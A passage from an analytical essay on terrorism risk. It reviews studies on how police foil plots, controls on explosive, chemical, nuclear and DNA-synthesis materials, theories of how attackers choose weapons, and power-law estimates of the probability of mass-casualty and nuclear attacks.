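*The Mobilization Puzzle* (Jensen, Doody and colleagues, 2023), a newer and much larger study, found that the public played an even bigger role in detection. It covers 1,433 extremist crimes and plots in the United States from 1990 to 2021, and classes a plot as mass-casualty if it killed or injured at least four people or was meant to. Among the mass-casualty plots that police foiled, the main source of discovery was a tip from the community in 33 per cent, an informant or undercover officer in 25 per cent, a relative or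 friend in almost 10 per cent, and police surveillance in only 2 per cent.

That last figure seems to contradict START's *Jihadist Terrorist Plots in the United States* (2017), in which Martha Crenshaw, Erik Dahl and Margaret Wilson studied 121 plots from 1993 to 2017. They found that 36 per cent of the foiled plots were stopped mainly through surveillance, 29 per cent through informants and 14 per cent through community tips. Surveillance was also the most common way plots were foiled in the allied countries they examined.

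The findings probably differ partly because Jensen's team recorded how the police first heard of a plot, while Crenshaw's recorded what mainly stopped it. If a neighbour's tip led to months of surveillance, Jensen's team could record the tip and Crenshaw's team the surveillance. The choice of cases also matters. Jensen's data cover every ideology, and in them the authorities used informants and undercover agents far more against jihadists than against other extremists. Neither study supports the idea that agents discover most plots unaided.

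Would-be attackers often reveal their own plans. Jensen and colleagues found an expressed or implied threat in 58 per cent of mass-casualty plots. Some threats reached friends or informants, and others appeared on social media, where strangers could see them. That may help the police, because earlier research found that friends and relatives are especially reluctant to report someone. (An AI company may also report a user who describes a planned attack.)

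Jensen estimates that a tip to the police lowers a plot's odds of success by 92 per cent, after accounting for other features of the plot. A plot with an even chance of success would then have about a 7 per cent chance, as its odds would fall from 1:1 to 0.08:1. The real effect may be smaller, since prosecutors and reporters have more reason to mention a tip when it stopped an attack.

### What share of plots do they stop?

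Published estimates range from less than half to more than four fifths, largely because researchers count different things.

| Source | Cases | Stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Strom and colleagues | 86 plots against American targets, 1999–2009 | 79% foiled |
| START (Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson) | 121 jihadist plots in the United States, 1993–2017 | 82% wholly or partly foiled |
| Jensen and colleagues | Mass-casualty plots in the United States, 1990–2021 | 64% foiled, another 8% failed |
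| Europol | 45 attacks and plots in the European Union, 2025 | 44% foiled, another 7% failed |

The last row comes from Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report 2026* (2026). The overall share of attacks foiled is low partly because police foiled none of the 12 left-wing and anarchist attacks, which mostly damaged buildings and vehicles and injured nobody. Police foiled 15 of the 24 jihadist attacks, or 63 per cent. Europol warns against judging the threat by counts of attacks, arrests and casualties alone.

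Counting attacks on property would also change the American figures. Strom's team left out more than 135 such attacks by animal rights and environmental groups, none of which the police had foiled. Adding just 135 of them would lower the share of plots stopped from 79 per cent (68 of 86) to 31 per cent (68 of 221). Leaving them out is sensible in a study of attacks meant to kill, but the 79 per cent figure applies only to plots of that kind.

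Plots involving undercover officers are harder to interpret. According to START, 12 plots that the authorities knew about from the earliest stage continued to the final stage. In most of these, undercover officers supplied inert weapons and waited for the suspect to use or collect them. Without the officers, some of these suspects might have found a real weapon, while others might never have got that far. In *The Plots that Failed*, Dahl (2011) collected 176 thwarted or failed plots against American targets over 25 years. He also notes that organisations which study terrorism prosecutions think the government has exaggerated how many plots it foiled.

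Researchers can reduce this problem by requiring evidence before they count a plot. A University of Oslo chronology of European jihadism includes a foiled plot only if there is sound evidence of a jihadist intention, a specified target (or an official statement that an attack was coming) and material steps towards carrying it out. Its compiler still has to make many judgements case by case. No public dataset can include plots that intelligence agencies have kept secret, so counts of foiled plots can be too low as well as too high.

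### Why the weapon affects the chance of discovery

Conventional attacks vary widely in how much preparation they need. Crenshaw, Dahl and Wilson found that bombings were more common among foiled jihadist plots and armed assaults more common among successful ones. Jensen's team offers a plausible reason, which is that explosives and toxic agents usually take a long time to acquire, assemble and store, giving other people more chance to become suspicious. Attackers often already own a gun, and in the United States an ordinary gun purchase doesn't arouse suspicion.

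American plots have been shifting from explosives towards firearms, which require less preparation. In Jensen's data, explosives featured in nearly half of plots in the 2000s but in 31.5 per cent from 2011 to 2021, while the share involving firearms nearly doubled to more than half. The trend seems to have continued. ISD's *The 2025 Annual Review of Plots and Attacks Across the US* (2026) found firearms in 69 per cent of incidents and explosives in 23 per cent, with some incidents involving both. WaterISAC, a security network for water utilities, puts the total at 39 attacks and 35 plots.

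Preparation times have also become shorter. Over the whole period, the average time from choosing a target to an arrest or attack was between one and two years. In the most recent decade, 90 per cent of plots took less than a year and some took only weeks.

Lone attackers may do better than groups mainly because they attempt simpler attacks and have fewer people to tell. In Strom's study, nearly 30 per cent of lone plotters reached the point of attack, compared with 16 per cent of groups. Among jihadists, Crenshaw's team found that 63 per cent of actual or possible lone wolves had some success. But Jensen's team found no statistically significant effect of acting alone once they allowed for the difficulty of the plot, the target, tips and informants.

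For CBRN weapons there are too few cases for statistics of this kind, and the argument rests on time and numbers of people. Suppose, with invented figures, that in each month of preparation there is a 3 per cent chance that somebody will notice and alert the police:

- over two months, the chance of discovery is 1 − 0.97² ≈ 6 per cent
- over five years, it is 1 − 0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 84 per cent

The second result depends heavily on the monthly chance of discovery. If it were 0.5 per cent, the probability of discovery within five years would be only about 26 per cent. Aum Shinrikyo worked on its weapons for about that long, and the Japanese police did not stop it before the Tokyo attack. A long project gives the authorities many opportunities to discover it, but somebody has to recognise what they are seeing and act on it.

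Authorities can probably recognize preparations for a nuclear weapon most easily, because a private person has almost no lawful reason to possess fissile material. Preparations for a chemical weapon are harder to recognize because industry uses toxic chemicals in large amounts. Biological weapons work may be the hardest to recognize. Chan and colleagues write that it often uses the same materials and technology as ordinary research, which makes harmful and beneficial projects difficult to tell apart. A scientist's coworkers can sometimes judge better than an outsider, since they know what the laboratory is supposed to be doing. But if the FBI was right that Bruce Ivins sent the anthrax letters, neither his coworkers nor the rules of his secure laboratory prevented them.

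### The rules on materials

Controls on materials keep some people from getting what they want and create a record or a refusal that may alert the police. Attackers may respond by choosing another weapon, which makes the overall benefit hard to estimate.

The European Union's current rules on explosives precursors have applied since 1 February 2021, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019). They limit sales to the public and require businesses, including online marketplaces, to report suspicious transactions. A revision is in preparation. *Regelverk mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, from Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, records a first notice from the European Commission in July 2024 and a public consultation from March to June 2025. The revision is partly meant to fix shortcomings found in an evaluation of the current rules.

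The EU is also considering a directive against firearms trafficking, which the Commission proposed in February 2026 (*Commission proposes new rules to combat the trafficking of illicit firearms*, 2026). On 4 December the member states agreed their position for negotiations with the European Parliament (The Brussels Times, *EU eyes tougher fight against firearms trafficking, targeting 3D-printed weapons*, 2026). The directive would set minimum rules on crimes and penalties across the EU, including for 3D-printed guns, but would not change the rules on legal ownership. It would therefore affect terrorists who get guns from criminals, but not those with a licence.

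The United States, by contrast, no longer enforces its Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards. These applied to sites that held certain quantities of any of about 300 chemicals, and the government had designated about 3,200 of those sites as high risk, according to the National Association of Manufacturers' *DHS Says Congress Should Restore Chemicals Program*. Government inspectors checked security at the sites, and the companies had to vet prospective employees for links to terrorism, Kinnard and Santana reported for the Associated Press.

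The programme had little open opposition. The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 to renew it, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage of a two-year extension in the Senate, as Axios (2023) reported, and the legal authority expired on 28 July 2023. CISA, which ran the programme, can no longer inspect sites under these rules or require them to follow their security plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. It encourages companies to maintain their security voluntarily. Representative Laurel Lee tried to revive the programme through an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to 3E, a chemical safety company.

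Even if no attack followed the lapse, this would be weak evidence that the programme was unnecessary. Large chemical attacks were already very rare, so several years without one would be likely whether or not the programme existed.

The main public record of incidents involving nuclear and radioactive material is the Incident and Trafficking Database of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). States report material that they have lost, recovered or found in unauthorized possession. The IAEA counted 4,243 reported incidents from 1993 to the end of 2023, of which 350, or about 8 per cent, had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. Most of the others involved problems such as lost equipment or improper disposal. Reporting is voluntary, so a rise in reports could mean more trafficking, better detectors or governments more willing to report.

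Biology has no close equivalent of that database, but companies that make DNA to order can check both the requested sequence and the customer before they ship anything. Chan and colleagues call DNA synthesis "a critical control point" because it turns a design on a computer into physical material. Researchers who develop vaccines and tests have good reasons to order sequences from dangerous organisms, so a match does not prove bad intent, and somebody still has to judge whether the customer and the purpose are legitimate.

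At first, the companies' screening was largely voluntary. In 2024 the US government published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it.

### When a low count means good policing

Attack databases show what remains after the authorities have done their work:

**attacks seen = attempts × share not stopped**

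British authorities have disrupted 19 late-stage attacks since the start of 2020, according to Counter Terror Business. A list of completed attacks would contain none of them. The formula has two unknowns on the right, so very different situations can produce the same low count. The numbers below are invented.

| | Few attempts | Many attempts, good policing |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts in ten years | 4 | 40 |
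| Share stopped | 50% | 95% |
| Attacks seen | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks seen if the share stopped falls by five percentage points | 2.2 | 4 |

Someone who looked only at the two attacks could not tell these countries apart. Slightly worse policing would hardly matter in the first country but would double the number of attacks in the second. A government that cut its police budget because attacks were rare could therefore be making a serious mistake in the second country.

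Counting foiled plots helps, since the first country would have two and the second 38. But undercover operations can inflate the number, secrecy can reduce it, and nobody can count the people who decided against an attack because they expected to be caught.

Some evidence suggests that the effect is real for CBRN weapons, which featured in seven of the 86 plots in Strom's study (8 per cent), compared with about 0.2 per cent of attacks in the GTD. One explanation is that police stop a larger share of CBRN plots than of others. But the study covers only American targets and excludes minor attacks, and people may find it easier to talk about exotic weapons than to obtain them. It also includes only seven CBRN cases, one of which was the anthrax letters.

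It is possible to ask how much the selection effect could be hiding. Guns and explosives have killed about 800 people for every death in a chemical attack. Suppose that the police stop half of all conventional plots and 95 per cent of chemical ones, and that the stopped plots would have killed as many people on average as the ones that went ahead. Without the police, conventional deaths would be twice as high and chemical deaths twenty times as high:

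**(800 × 2) ÷ (1 × 20) = 80**

This large correction reduces the ratio from 800 to 80, but conventional weapons remain far ahead. For the ratio to fall to 1, the police would have to be stopping all but one in every 1,600 chemical plots, and the studies of foiled plots contain no evidence of a rate that high.

The assumption that stopped plots resemble completed ones is doubtful. Plots that take years and involve many people give the police the most chances to detect them, and they may also be the most ambitious. If so, the plots missing from the record of attacks include a disproportionate share of those that would have done the most harm.

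## How do attackers choose among weapons?

Some terrorists want to kill as many people as possible, and only difficulty, cost and the police hold them back. Others want publicity, a concession or the respect of their comrades, and a very high death toll may not help them get it. Warnings about CBRN terrorism often assume that all terrorists belong to the first group. If the second group's aims partly explain why CBRN attacks are rare, the attacks would stay fairly rare even if the weapons became easier to obtain.

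The low death tolls in a database can't by themselves show whether a weapon failed or did what the attacker wanted. The IRA's mortar attacks on Heathrow, for example, killed nobody. The weapons attackers choose when they have several options are better evidence.

### A group with aims and a budget

Economists usually treat a terrorist group as a rational organisation with limited resources. In the model that Enders and Sandler (2001) set out in *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99*, a group divides its resources between legal activities, such as propaganda, and attacks. An attack succeeds with probability π, and the group wants the highest value of:

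**expected utility = π × U(success) + (1 − π) × U(failure)**

U is how much the group values each outcome. Success brings a gain, and failure brings a penalty that includes wasted resources, lost members and the cost of training replacements. The group divides its budget among kinds of attack so that the last dollar spent on each brings the same expected gain. If the last dollar spent on bombings brought more than the last dollar spent on kidnappings, the group could do better by moving money to bombings.

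Besides deaths, the gain can include publicity, fear, or the symbolic effect of hitting a particular target. A massacre that disgusts the group's donors would reduce the gain. Reliability matters because it raises π. A weapon that might kill thousands but takes years of work and usually fails can easily be worth less to a group than one that kills ten people and nearly always works.

The model's weakness is that "gain" can mean almost anything, so an analyst can make nearly any choice look rational afterwards. The model needs to make predictions that could turn out wrong.

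*Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017) used data on more than 350 terrorist organisations to test whether a group's size and goals affect its choice of weapons. The paper reasoned that a gun exposes its user to more risk than a bomb does, so groups with few recruits should avoid guns. But guns are more precise, and a group that wants to keep order in a territory needs them. The study found that both size and goals affected the choice. This fits the recent pattern in the Sahel, where JNIM and Islamic State fight over territory and rely mainly on armed assaults.

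The theory did not fit militias or groups with transnational goals. The second exception makes it harder to apply the theory to CBRN weapons, because al-Qaeda and Islamic State both had such goals. The theory also explains little about individuals. Omar Mateen, who attacked alone in Orlando, used guns even though he had no recruits to spare. An attacker who expects to die may disregard the risk to the shooter.

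*Rifling Through the Terrorists' Arsenal*, a study of groups' weapon choices, found that many groups departed widely from the average mix. Hamas, for example, used mortars and rockets unusually often. The study describes two strategies: keeping many kinds of weapon so that a suitable one is available, which requires people who stay skilled with each, and concentrating on weapons that work for many purposes. Guns and explosives suit the second strategy well. A biological weapon seems a poor fit for either, since it has few uses and would occupy skilled people for a long time.

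### Comrades before politics

In *What Terrorists Really Want*, Abrahms (2008) accepts that terrorists are rational, but thinks they use terrorism primarily to form "strong affective ties with fellow terrorists" rather than to achieve political ends.

Abrahms bases this on seven habits that make little sense for a group pursuing political goals. The security writer Bruce Schneier summarizes them in *The Seven Habits of Highly Ineffective Terrorists*. One is attacking civilians, which has a poor record of persuading them to give the attackers what they want. openDemocracy's *Insurgency vs Terrorism*, based on Abrahms's research, explains why with the example of al-Qaeda. The group said it attacked the United States to change American policy in the Middle East, but most Americans concluded that it just wanted to kill them and destroy their way of life, so their government went on the offensive.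 Groups that attack soldiers and state targets have done better, because the other side can see that they object to a policy.

If that is right, killing more civilians makes concessions less likely, and a CBRN attack that killed thousands would presumably be the worst choice for a group with demands. But Abrahms also argues that many groups don't choose their methods for political results, which weakens this reason to expect restraint.

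Chenoweth, Miller and colleagues (2009) disagreed, arguing in *What Makes Terrorists Tick* that a strategic account can explain all seven puzzles if it considers what happens inside a group, particularly between leaders and the people they depend on. A leader might order an attack to keep followers loyal even though it damages the cause abroad. A simpler objection is that a group's failure to achieve its goals doesn't prove it wasn't pursuing them, just as a business's failure doesn't prove its owners weren't trying to make money.

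The two accounts probably describe different people in the same organisation, and perhaps different motives in the same person. Both predict that most groups will use conventional weapons. A strategist prefers them because they work, while someone who wants comradeship or status gets more from a shared, dangerous operation than from years in a laboratory while others fight.

The accounts differ on what could change a group's choice of weapon. A political group might drop a biological project if it horrified their supporters, but members who mostly want one another's admiration might continue as long as the group admired the project. Aum Shinrikyo looks more like the second kind of group, because its members were so eager to please Asahara.

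### Does wanting mass casualties lead to an unusual weapon?

In *Comparing Motives and Outcomes of Mass Casualty Terrorism*, Parachini (2001) examined the view, common in the 1990s, that a new breed of terrorist wanted to maximise casualties and would therefore turn to CBRN weapons. He found only three mass-casualty attacks with unconventional weapons in the previous 25 years: the Rajneesh cult's salmonella poisoning, a chlorine attack by the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, and Aum's use of sarin. He compared these with the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993, Oklahoma City in 1995 and the American embassies in Africa in 1998, which showed how easily terrorists could obtain and deliver powerful conventional weapons.

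The attackers' motives overlapped across weapon types. People who set out to cause mass casualties often saw themselves as victims at war with an oppressor, and thought this justified the killing. Parachini therefore suspected that American policy focused too much on unconventional weapons and too little on mass-casualty attacks of every kind.

The Rajneesh cult wanted to influence a local election, the Tamil Tigers wanted a separate state, and Aum was preparing for the apocalypse. These differences make it hard to describe a typical CBRN attacker, though three cases are too few to rule out a link between motive and weapon. The September 11 attacks are better evidence for Parachini's main point. Al-Qaeda had tried to get nuclear and biological weapons, but it used hijacked airliners for its deadliest attack.

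Biological weapons have a further disadvantage for attackers with political aims, who, as Olvera explains, can't control when a virus spreads or whom it reaches. Trying to protect their own people first would reveal the plan, because a vaccination programme is hard to hide. Most political violence depends on control over timing and targets. An epidemic might reach the population that a separatist movement claims to defend. A group that demands the release of prisoners has to be able to stop its violence once they are freed, which it couldn't do with an epidemic.

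Olvera concludes that a bomb, a gun, a chemical weapon or a cyberattack will serve almost any practical goal better than a biological weapon. The argument is strongest for contagious diseases and weaker for agents that don't pass from person to person, whose effects are easier to confine. The anthrax letters were addressed to named people, and the Oregon poisoning stayed local. Even so, the letters also killed two postal workers.

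It also does not apply to nuclear weapons. A group could decide when to use one, and might gain a lot from having one without using it. Bin Laden's false claim to have a nuclear deterrent suggests he understood this.

### A preference for what already works

*Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* (Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin, 2026) discusses two attempts to list what makes a tool attractive to terrorists. The criminologists Ronald Clarke and Graeme Newman use the acronym MURDEROUS, for multi-purpose, undetectable, removable, destructive, enjoyable, reliable, obtainable, uncomplicated and safe. The political scientist Audrey Kurth Cronin's list overlaps with theirs and adds qualities such as being cheap, mature and commercially available.

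Only one of the nine items in the first list, "destructive", concerns the amount of harm. A gun does fairly well on most of the others, whereas a biological weapon would do badly on "reliable", "uncomplicated" and "safe". But the list gives no weights, so we can't use it to judge how much extra destruction would make up for poor reliability. Glazzard and colleagues note that nobody has validated either list. Citing other research, they add that a tool also has to fit a movement's morals and culture.

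History supports their view more than the lists do. Glazzard and colleagues argue that terrorists have been quick to adopt new ways of communicating, from nineteenth-century newspapers to social media, but conservative about how they attack. While presidents and prime ministers were warning about weapons of mass destruction and then cyberterrorism, terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. Glazzard and colleagues say terrorists do experiment, but rarely with the most advanced science or technology.

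In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Byman and Subrahmanian (2026) similarly regard terrorists more as capable adopters of technology than as pioneers. Juelich (2026) gives an example of such adoption in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up*, reporting that Boko Haram, the Nigerian jihadist group, has already brought AI into its combat and daily operations.

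Terrorists use guns and bombs because they are cheap, available and dependable. Their preference for such weapons is reassuring only while CBRN weapons lack those qualities, because it would count in favour of any that acquired them. Adopters also need someone else to use a weapon first, so they might be slow to take up a new one and then take it up quickly after one visible success.

### What happened when airports installed metal detectors

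If attackers weigh the drawbacks and benefits of their options, making one kind of attack harder should push some of them towards another. The best-known evidence of this substitution comes from the metal detectors that American and other airports installed from January 1973 onwards.

Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, counted several types of transnational attack (those involving more than one country) in each quarter from 1968 to 1988. They wanted to know whether the numbers shifted after six policies, including the metal detectors. Simply comparing hijackings before and after 1973 would have missed any effect on other attacks, so they modelled the different types together. In simplified form, the model was:

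**attacks of one type this quarter = effect of earlier attacks of all types + shifts after each policy + chance**

Hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell after airports installed metal detectors, but kidnappings, assassinations and "barricade missions", in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages, increased. Securing embassies also reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations. The Reagan administration's tougher laws and its 1986 air raid on Libya had no noticeable lasting effect on attacks against American interests.

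Hijacking and kidnapping are natural substitutes because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and wide publicity, as Bandyopadhyay and Sandler (2023) point out in *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies*. The switch from hijacking to kidnapping may have made matters worse in one respect, since the kidnappings of the 1970s caused more casualties than the hijackings did. The drop in hijackings also partly reversed between 1978 and 1981, when attackers had adapted to metal detectors.

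Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, pooled the results of five studies of airport security in this period:

| Type of attack | Average change per period | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Hijackings | −6.25 | −8.79 to −3.14 |
| Other attacks | +6.75 | +3.68 to +9.82 |
| All findings together | −0.96 | −2.91 to +1.00 |

The table doesn't establish that the detectors achieved nothing overall. The last interval includes zero, so the data can't distinguish a modest improvement from no change. The averages also combine results for different types of attack, so they do not mean that each prevented hijacking led to one attack elsewhere. The five studies are far from independent, since Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of them and most relied on the same chronology of attacks. CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings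 at Airports*, a US Justice Department summary, rates the measures "promising" against hijackings and warns that the data are of little use for judging airport security today.

The evidence for the fall in hijackings is stronger. In *Testing a Rational Choice Model*, Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) used a different method, estimating how the risk of a new hijacking attempt changed over time, and also found fewer attempts after airports introduced metal detectors and put police at passenger checkpoints. But many hijackers in those years only wanted to get to Cuba, so the fall in hijackings may overstate how many terrorists changed their plans. The embassy result is less certain, because Lum and colleagues found no statistically significant effect when they pooled the studies of embassy and diplomatic protection.

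Counting attacks also treats a hijacking and a kidnapping as equally serious. After September 11 this is plainly wrong, because a security measure that leads terrorists to replace a few hijackings with the same number of kidnappings might prevent the worst attack on record without changing the count. In 1975, equal weighting may have seemed fair, or even to overstate the harm from hijackings.

Attackers who can't get one weapon tend to switch to a similar one. Someone who can't make a bomb is much more likely to look for a gun, a knife or a vehicle than to start a biological programme, and the American shift from explosives to firearms is consistent with this. Tighter controls on conventional weapons are therefore unlikely to drive many people to CBRN weapons. Controls on CBRN materials should push attackers towards conventional weapons, which usually do less harm per attack. Enders and Sandler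 argued in 2001 that governments should aim to shift terrorists to less harmful attacks, while also reducing their resources so that every kind of attack becomes harder.

### People who don't share the restraints

The typical group described above may not be the one to worry about. A cult that welcomes the end of the world has no reason to mind that an epidemic is uncontrollable. It has no political demand that an attack could undermine, and perhaps no wider public whose support it wants. Lone attackers have no organisation to protect or recruits to lose, and some may want status among strangers online, who might admire a high death toll. Olvera, who is generally sceptical of alarm about biological weapons, accepts that new kinds of actors could change the calculation, such as people whose lives have been upended by large economic changes.

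Some evidence suggests that willingness to break taboos affects the choice of weapon. In *Breaking taboos*, Asal, Avdan and Ackerman (2023) studied 140 insurgent groups between 1998 and 2012 and found that those that attacked cultural sites were more likely to pursue and use CBRN weapons. They interpret both behaviours as a willingness to violate accepted norms for shock value. A group that wants to spread fear might therefore choose a CBRN weapon deliberately, which weakens the idea that these weapons appeal only to the irrational. The finding is a correlation, however, and the data cover crude weapons as well as sophisticated ones.

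A small minority could account for a large share of the attempts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group in a hundred lacks the usual restraints and is 50 times as likely as any other group to try a biological weapon. Its share of all attempts would be:

**50 ÷ (99 + 50) ≈ 34 per cent**

Someone who surveyed the hundred groups would correctly find that nearly all of them had little interest, but would miss the unrestrained group that accounts for a third of the danger. That group's share of the expected harm would be even larger if it also aimed for far more deaths.

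Trager argues in *Deterring Terrorism* that even terrorists with intense religious beliefs are not too irrational to be deterred, and that their supporters are often less committed. A major attack takes a long time to prepare and usually requires help from some of these supporters early on. In Indonesia, for example, Yazid Sufaat could not get the help he needed for al-Qaeda's anthrax project.

That protection depends on attackers needing help from others, so it works better against a cult than against a skilled insider like Bruce Ivins (if the FBI was right that he mailed the 2001 anthrax letters). It would weaken if one person could do the work of several. For now, few people have both the skill and the desire to use it, and Aum's experience suggests that the traits that remove restraint may also make the work harder.

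## Can a rarely used weapon be the greater risk?

A rarely used weapon can be the greater risk if a single successful attack would do enough harm. Comparing the risks requires knowing how likely such an attack is, but for the most destructive weapons there have been no successful attacks from which to calculate that probability. There have been thousands of successful conventional attacks, so they are the best test of how much we can learn about rare, enormous attacks from a record of ordinary ones.

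### From small attacks to large ones

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, asked whether the September 11 attacks were a statistical outlier. They used the RAND-MIPT database, which lists 13,274 deadly terrorist events worldwide from 1968 to 2007. Only 994 of these, or 7.5 per cent, killed ten or more people.

Above ten deaths, the sizes of the attacks fit a power law, a curve on which attacks become rarer by the same factor each time the death toll rises tenfold. An exponent describes how steep the curve is, and here it is about 2.4. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, the share that kill at least x is:

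**P(X ≥ x) = (x/10)⁻¹·⁴**

(The exponent is 1.4 here because the formula adds together all attacks of size x or larger, not just those of exactly that size.) For two round numbers it gives:

- for 100 deaths, 10⁻¹·⁴ ≈ 0.04, or 4 per cent of these attacks
- for 1,000 deaths, 100⁻¹·⁴ ≈ 0.0016, or 0.16 per cent

A tenfold rise in deaths therefore makes an attack about 25 times rarer. This decline is slow compared with most things people measure, which gives the curve a heavy tail. Some attacks kill a hundred times as many people as the typical attack on this curve, whereas nobody is even ten times as tall as the average person. If the curve continued indefinitely, the 4 per cent of attacks with at least 100 deaths would account for about 40 per cent of all the deaths, and the 0.16 per cent with at least 1,000 would account for about 16 per cent.

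An average taken over a few years will usually be too low, because most short periods miss the largest attacks. The problem is worse for international attacks, for which Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of about 1.9. A power law with an exponent of 2 or less has no finite average. Real attacks can't kill more people than there are, so the true average must be finite, but any estimate of it depends heavily on the largest death toll the analyst considers possible.

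### Was September 11 a fluke?

To estimate the chance of an attack as large as the one on New York, which they put at 2,749 deaths, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, a method that measures uncertainty by resampling the data:

1. They removed the September 11 attack, so that it could not affect the estimate of its own probability.
2. They drew a new set of events at random from the rest, putting each one back after drawing it. Some events therefore appeared several times in the new set and others not at all.
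3. They fitted a curve to the larger events in that set.
4. They used the curve to calculate the chance that at least one event would reach 2,749 deaths.
5. They repeated the process 10,000 times and averaged the results, using the spread to show the uncertainty.

A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. According to the formula, about one in 2,600 attacks above the threshold would be that large, so the expected number among 994 attacks is 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻⁰·³⁸, or about 32 per cent.

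Other curves fit the data about as well as a power law, and they make very large attacks somewhat rarer.

| Curve | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law above 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law with an estimated threshold | 35% | 18–67% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The estimated probability of an attack on the scale of September 11 in those forty years therefore ranges from 11 to 35 per cent, which makes such an attack unlikely, but not extremely so. The estimate from the GTD was higher, at 53 per cent, but its interval (12 to 85 per cent) is so wide that the estimate adds little.

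Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of another attack as large as September 11 between 2012 and 2021. They put it at 19 to 46 per cent if deadly attacks continued at the 2007 rate, and at 4 to 12 per cent if they fell to a fifth of that rate. No attack that large took place. Since that was the more likely outcome in both cases, it is only weak evidence about whether the method works.

The forecast shows that the chance of a huge attack depends closely on the number of ordinary ones. On this view, a government that reduces routine bombings also reduces the chance of a catastrophic one.

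### Estimates for each weapon

The same method gives a separate estimate for each type of weapon.

| Weapon | Chance of at least one attack with 2,749 or more deaths, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37% | 17–77% |
| Fire | 14% | 1–34% |
| Firearms | 12% | 2–32% |
| Other or unknown | 6% | 0–24% |
| Chemical or biological | 2% | 0–9% |
| Knives | 1% | 0–2% |

The figures add up to more than the overall estimate of 56 per cent because some simulated histories contained more than one such attack. Clauset and Woodard found that chemical and biological attacks have a heavier tail than attacks with guns or bombs, but not heavy enough to make up for their rarity at every size.

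An attack of this size is estimated to be about 16 times as likely with explosives as with chemical and biological weapons. This gap is much smaller than the one in total deaths, where guns and explosives together have killed about 800 times as many people as chemical weapons. How much smaller is unclear, because the interval for chemical and biological attacks of this size goes down to zero.

The journal published six replies to the study, all titled *Discussion of "Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events"*. In one of them, Mohler (2013) questioned whether one curve can describe attacks with every type of weapon. If the curve has an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5% chance that the largest of 994 attacks would kill more than about 12,000 people. If attackers with knives or guns could never kill that many, the curve must be wrong for those weapons, at least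 for the largest attacks.

Mohler also re-examined explosives and found that bombings that killed more than 80 people become rarer faster than the power law predicts as the death toll rises. Fitting a separate curve to these 43 attacks reduced the estimate for explosives from 37 per cent to about 4 per cent. He acknowledged that 43 attacks might be too few to fit a curve reliably.

Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested the bootstrap on artificial data for which they knew the right answer. A 90 per cent interval should contain that answer nine times in ten. The intervals came close to that rate in four of the six tests, but in the other two they contained the answer only 64 and 71 per cent of the time. The real uncertainty may therefore be greater than the intervals indicate.

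In a *Rejoinder*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) defended simple curves, arguing that a more flexible one can fit chance patterns in a small sample. They agreed that their study was not the final word. Both sides make reasonable arguments about bombings. But if the treatment of 43 attacks can change the estimate for the best-documented weapon by a factor of nine, the 2 per cent figure for chemical and biological weapons deserves very little confidence.

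### What 56 years without an attack can show

The risk from a weapon with no comparable precedent is harder to estimate, because the curve comes from shootings, bombings and fires and contains no information about a weapon that works differently. Extending the curve to attacks that kill a million people therefore produces a worthless number. It implies that one in ten million attacks above the threshold is that large, which at about 25 attacks above the threshold a year means one every 400,000 years.

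The method also assumes that the causes of terrorist attacks stay much the same over time. White (2013), in another of the replies, illustrated the danger of this assumption with assassinations of American presidents. There had been none before 1865, so a forecaster in 1864 who relied on history would have expected none in the next forty years, but there were three. A forecaster in 1902 who projected from those forty years would have expected about five in the twentieth century, but there was one.

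For nuclear terrorism there is only a blank record. No terrorist has set off a nuclear weapon in the 56 years since 1970, when the GTD begins. To see what that can rule out, suppose that the chance is the same every year, and call it p. The highest value of p that would still leave a 5 per cent chance of 56 blank years is:

**(1 − p)⁵⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 5 per cent a year**

Dividing 3 by the number of years gives nearly the same answer, 3/56, or 5.4 per cent. This is an upper bound, not a best estimate. The real chance could be 3 per cent a year or one in a billion, since both are compatible with 56 years without an event.

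The record can at least rule out the most alarming claims. The nuclear policy blog Arms Control Wonk (2007) criticised an estimate that the chance of an attack was 20 per cent a year, pointing out that this compounds to nearly 90 per cent over a decade. If the estimate had been right, the chance of no attack between 2007 and 2026 would have been about 1 in 70.

Perhaps no group in the 1970s had both the desire and the ability to try, so the early years may not count. Using only the 36 years since 1990 raises the upper bound to about 8 per cent a year.

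The people to worry about may not appear in the record of past biological attacks. Kaufman (2023), in *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks*, accepts that biological attacks by small groups have killed very few people, but argues that falling technical barriers could bring in a different kind of attacker, one who wants to end human life altogether. Such a person has no use for a small attack, so a history of small attacks, or of years without any, is weak evidence about the risk they pose.

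This is a good reason not to treat the record as an upper limit, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high. It also probably overstates how hard such people would be to notice. Aum Shinrikyo had apocalyptic aims but still left a trail of failed attempts, because it had to find out whether its weapons worked.

### One in a million or 29 per cent?

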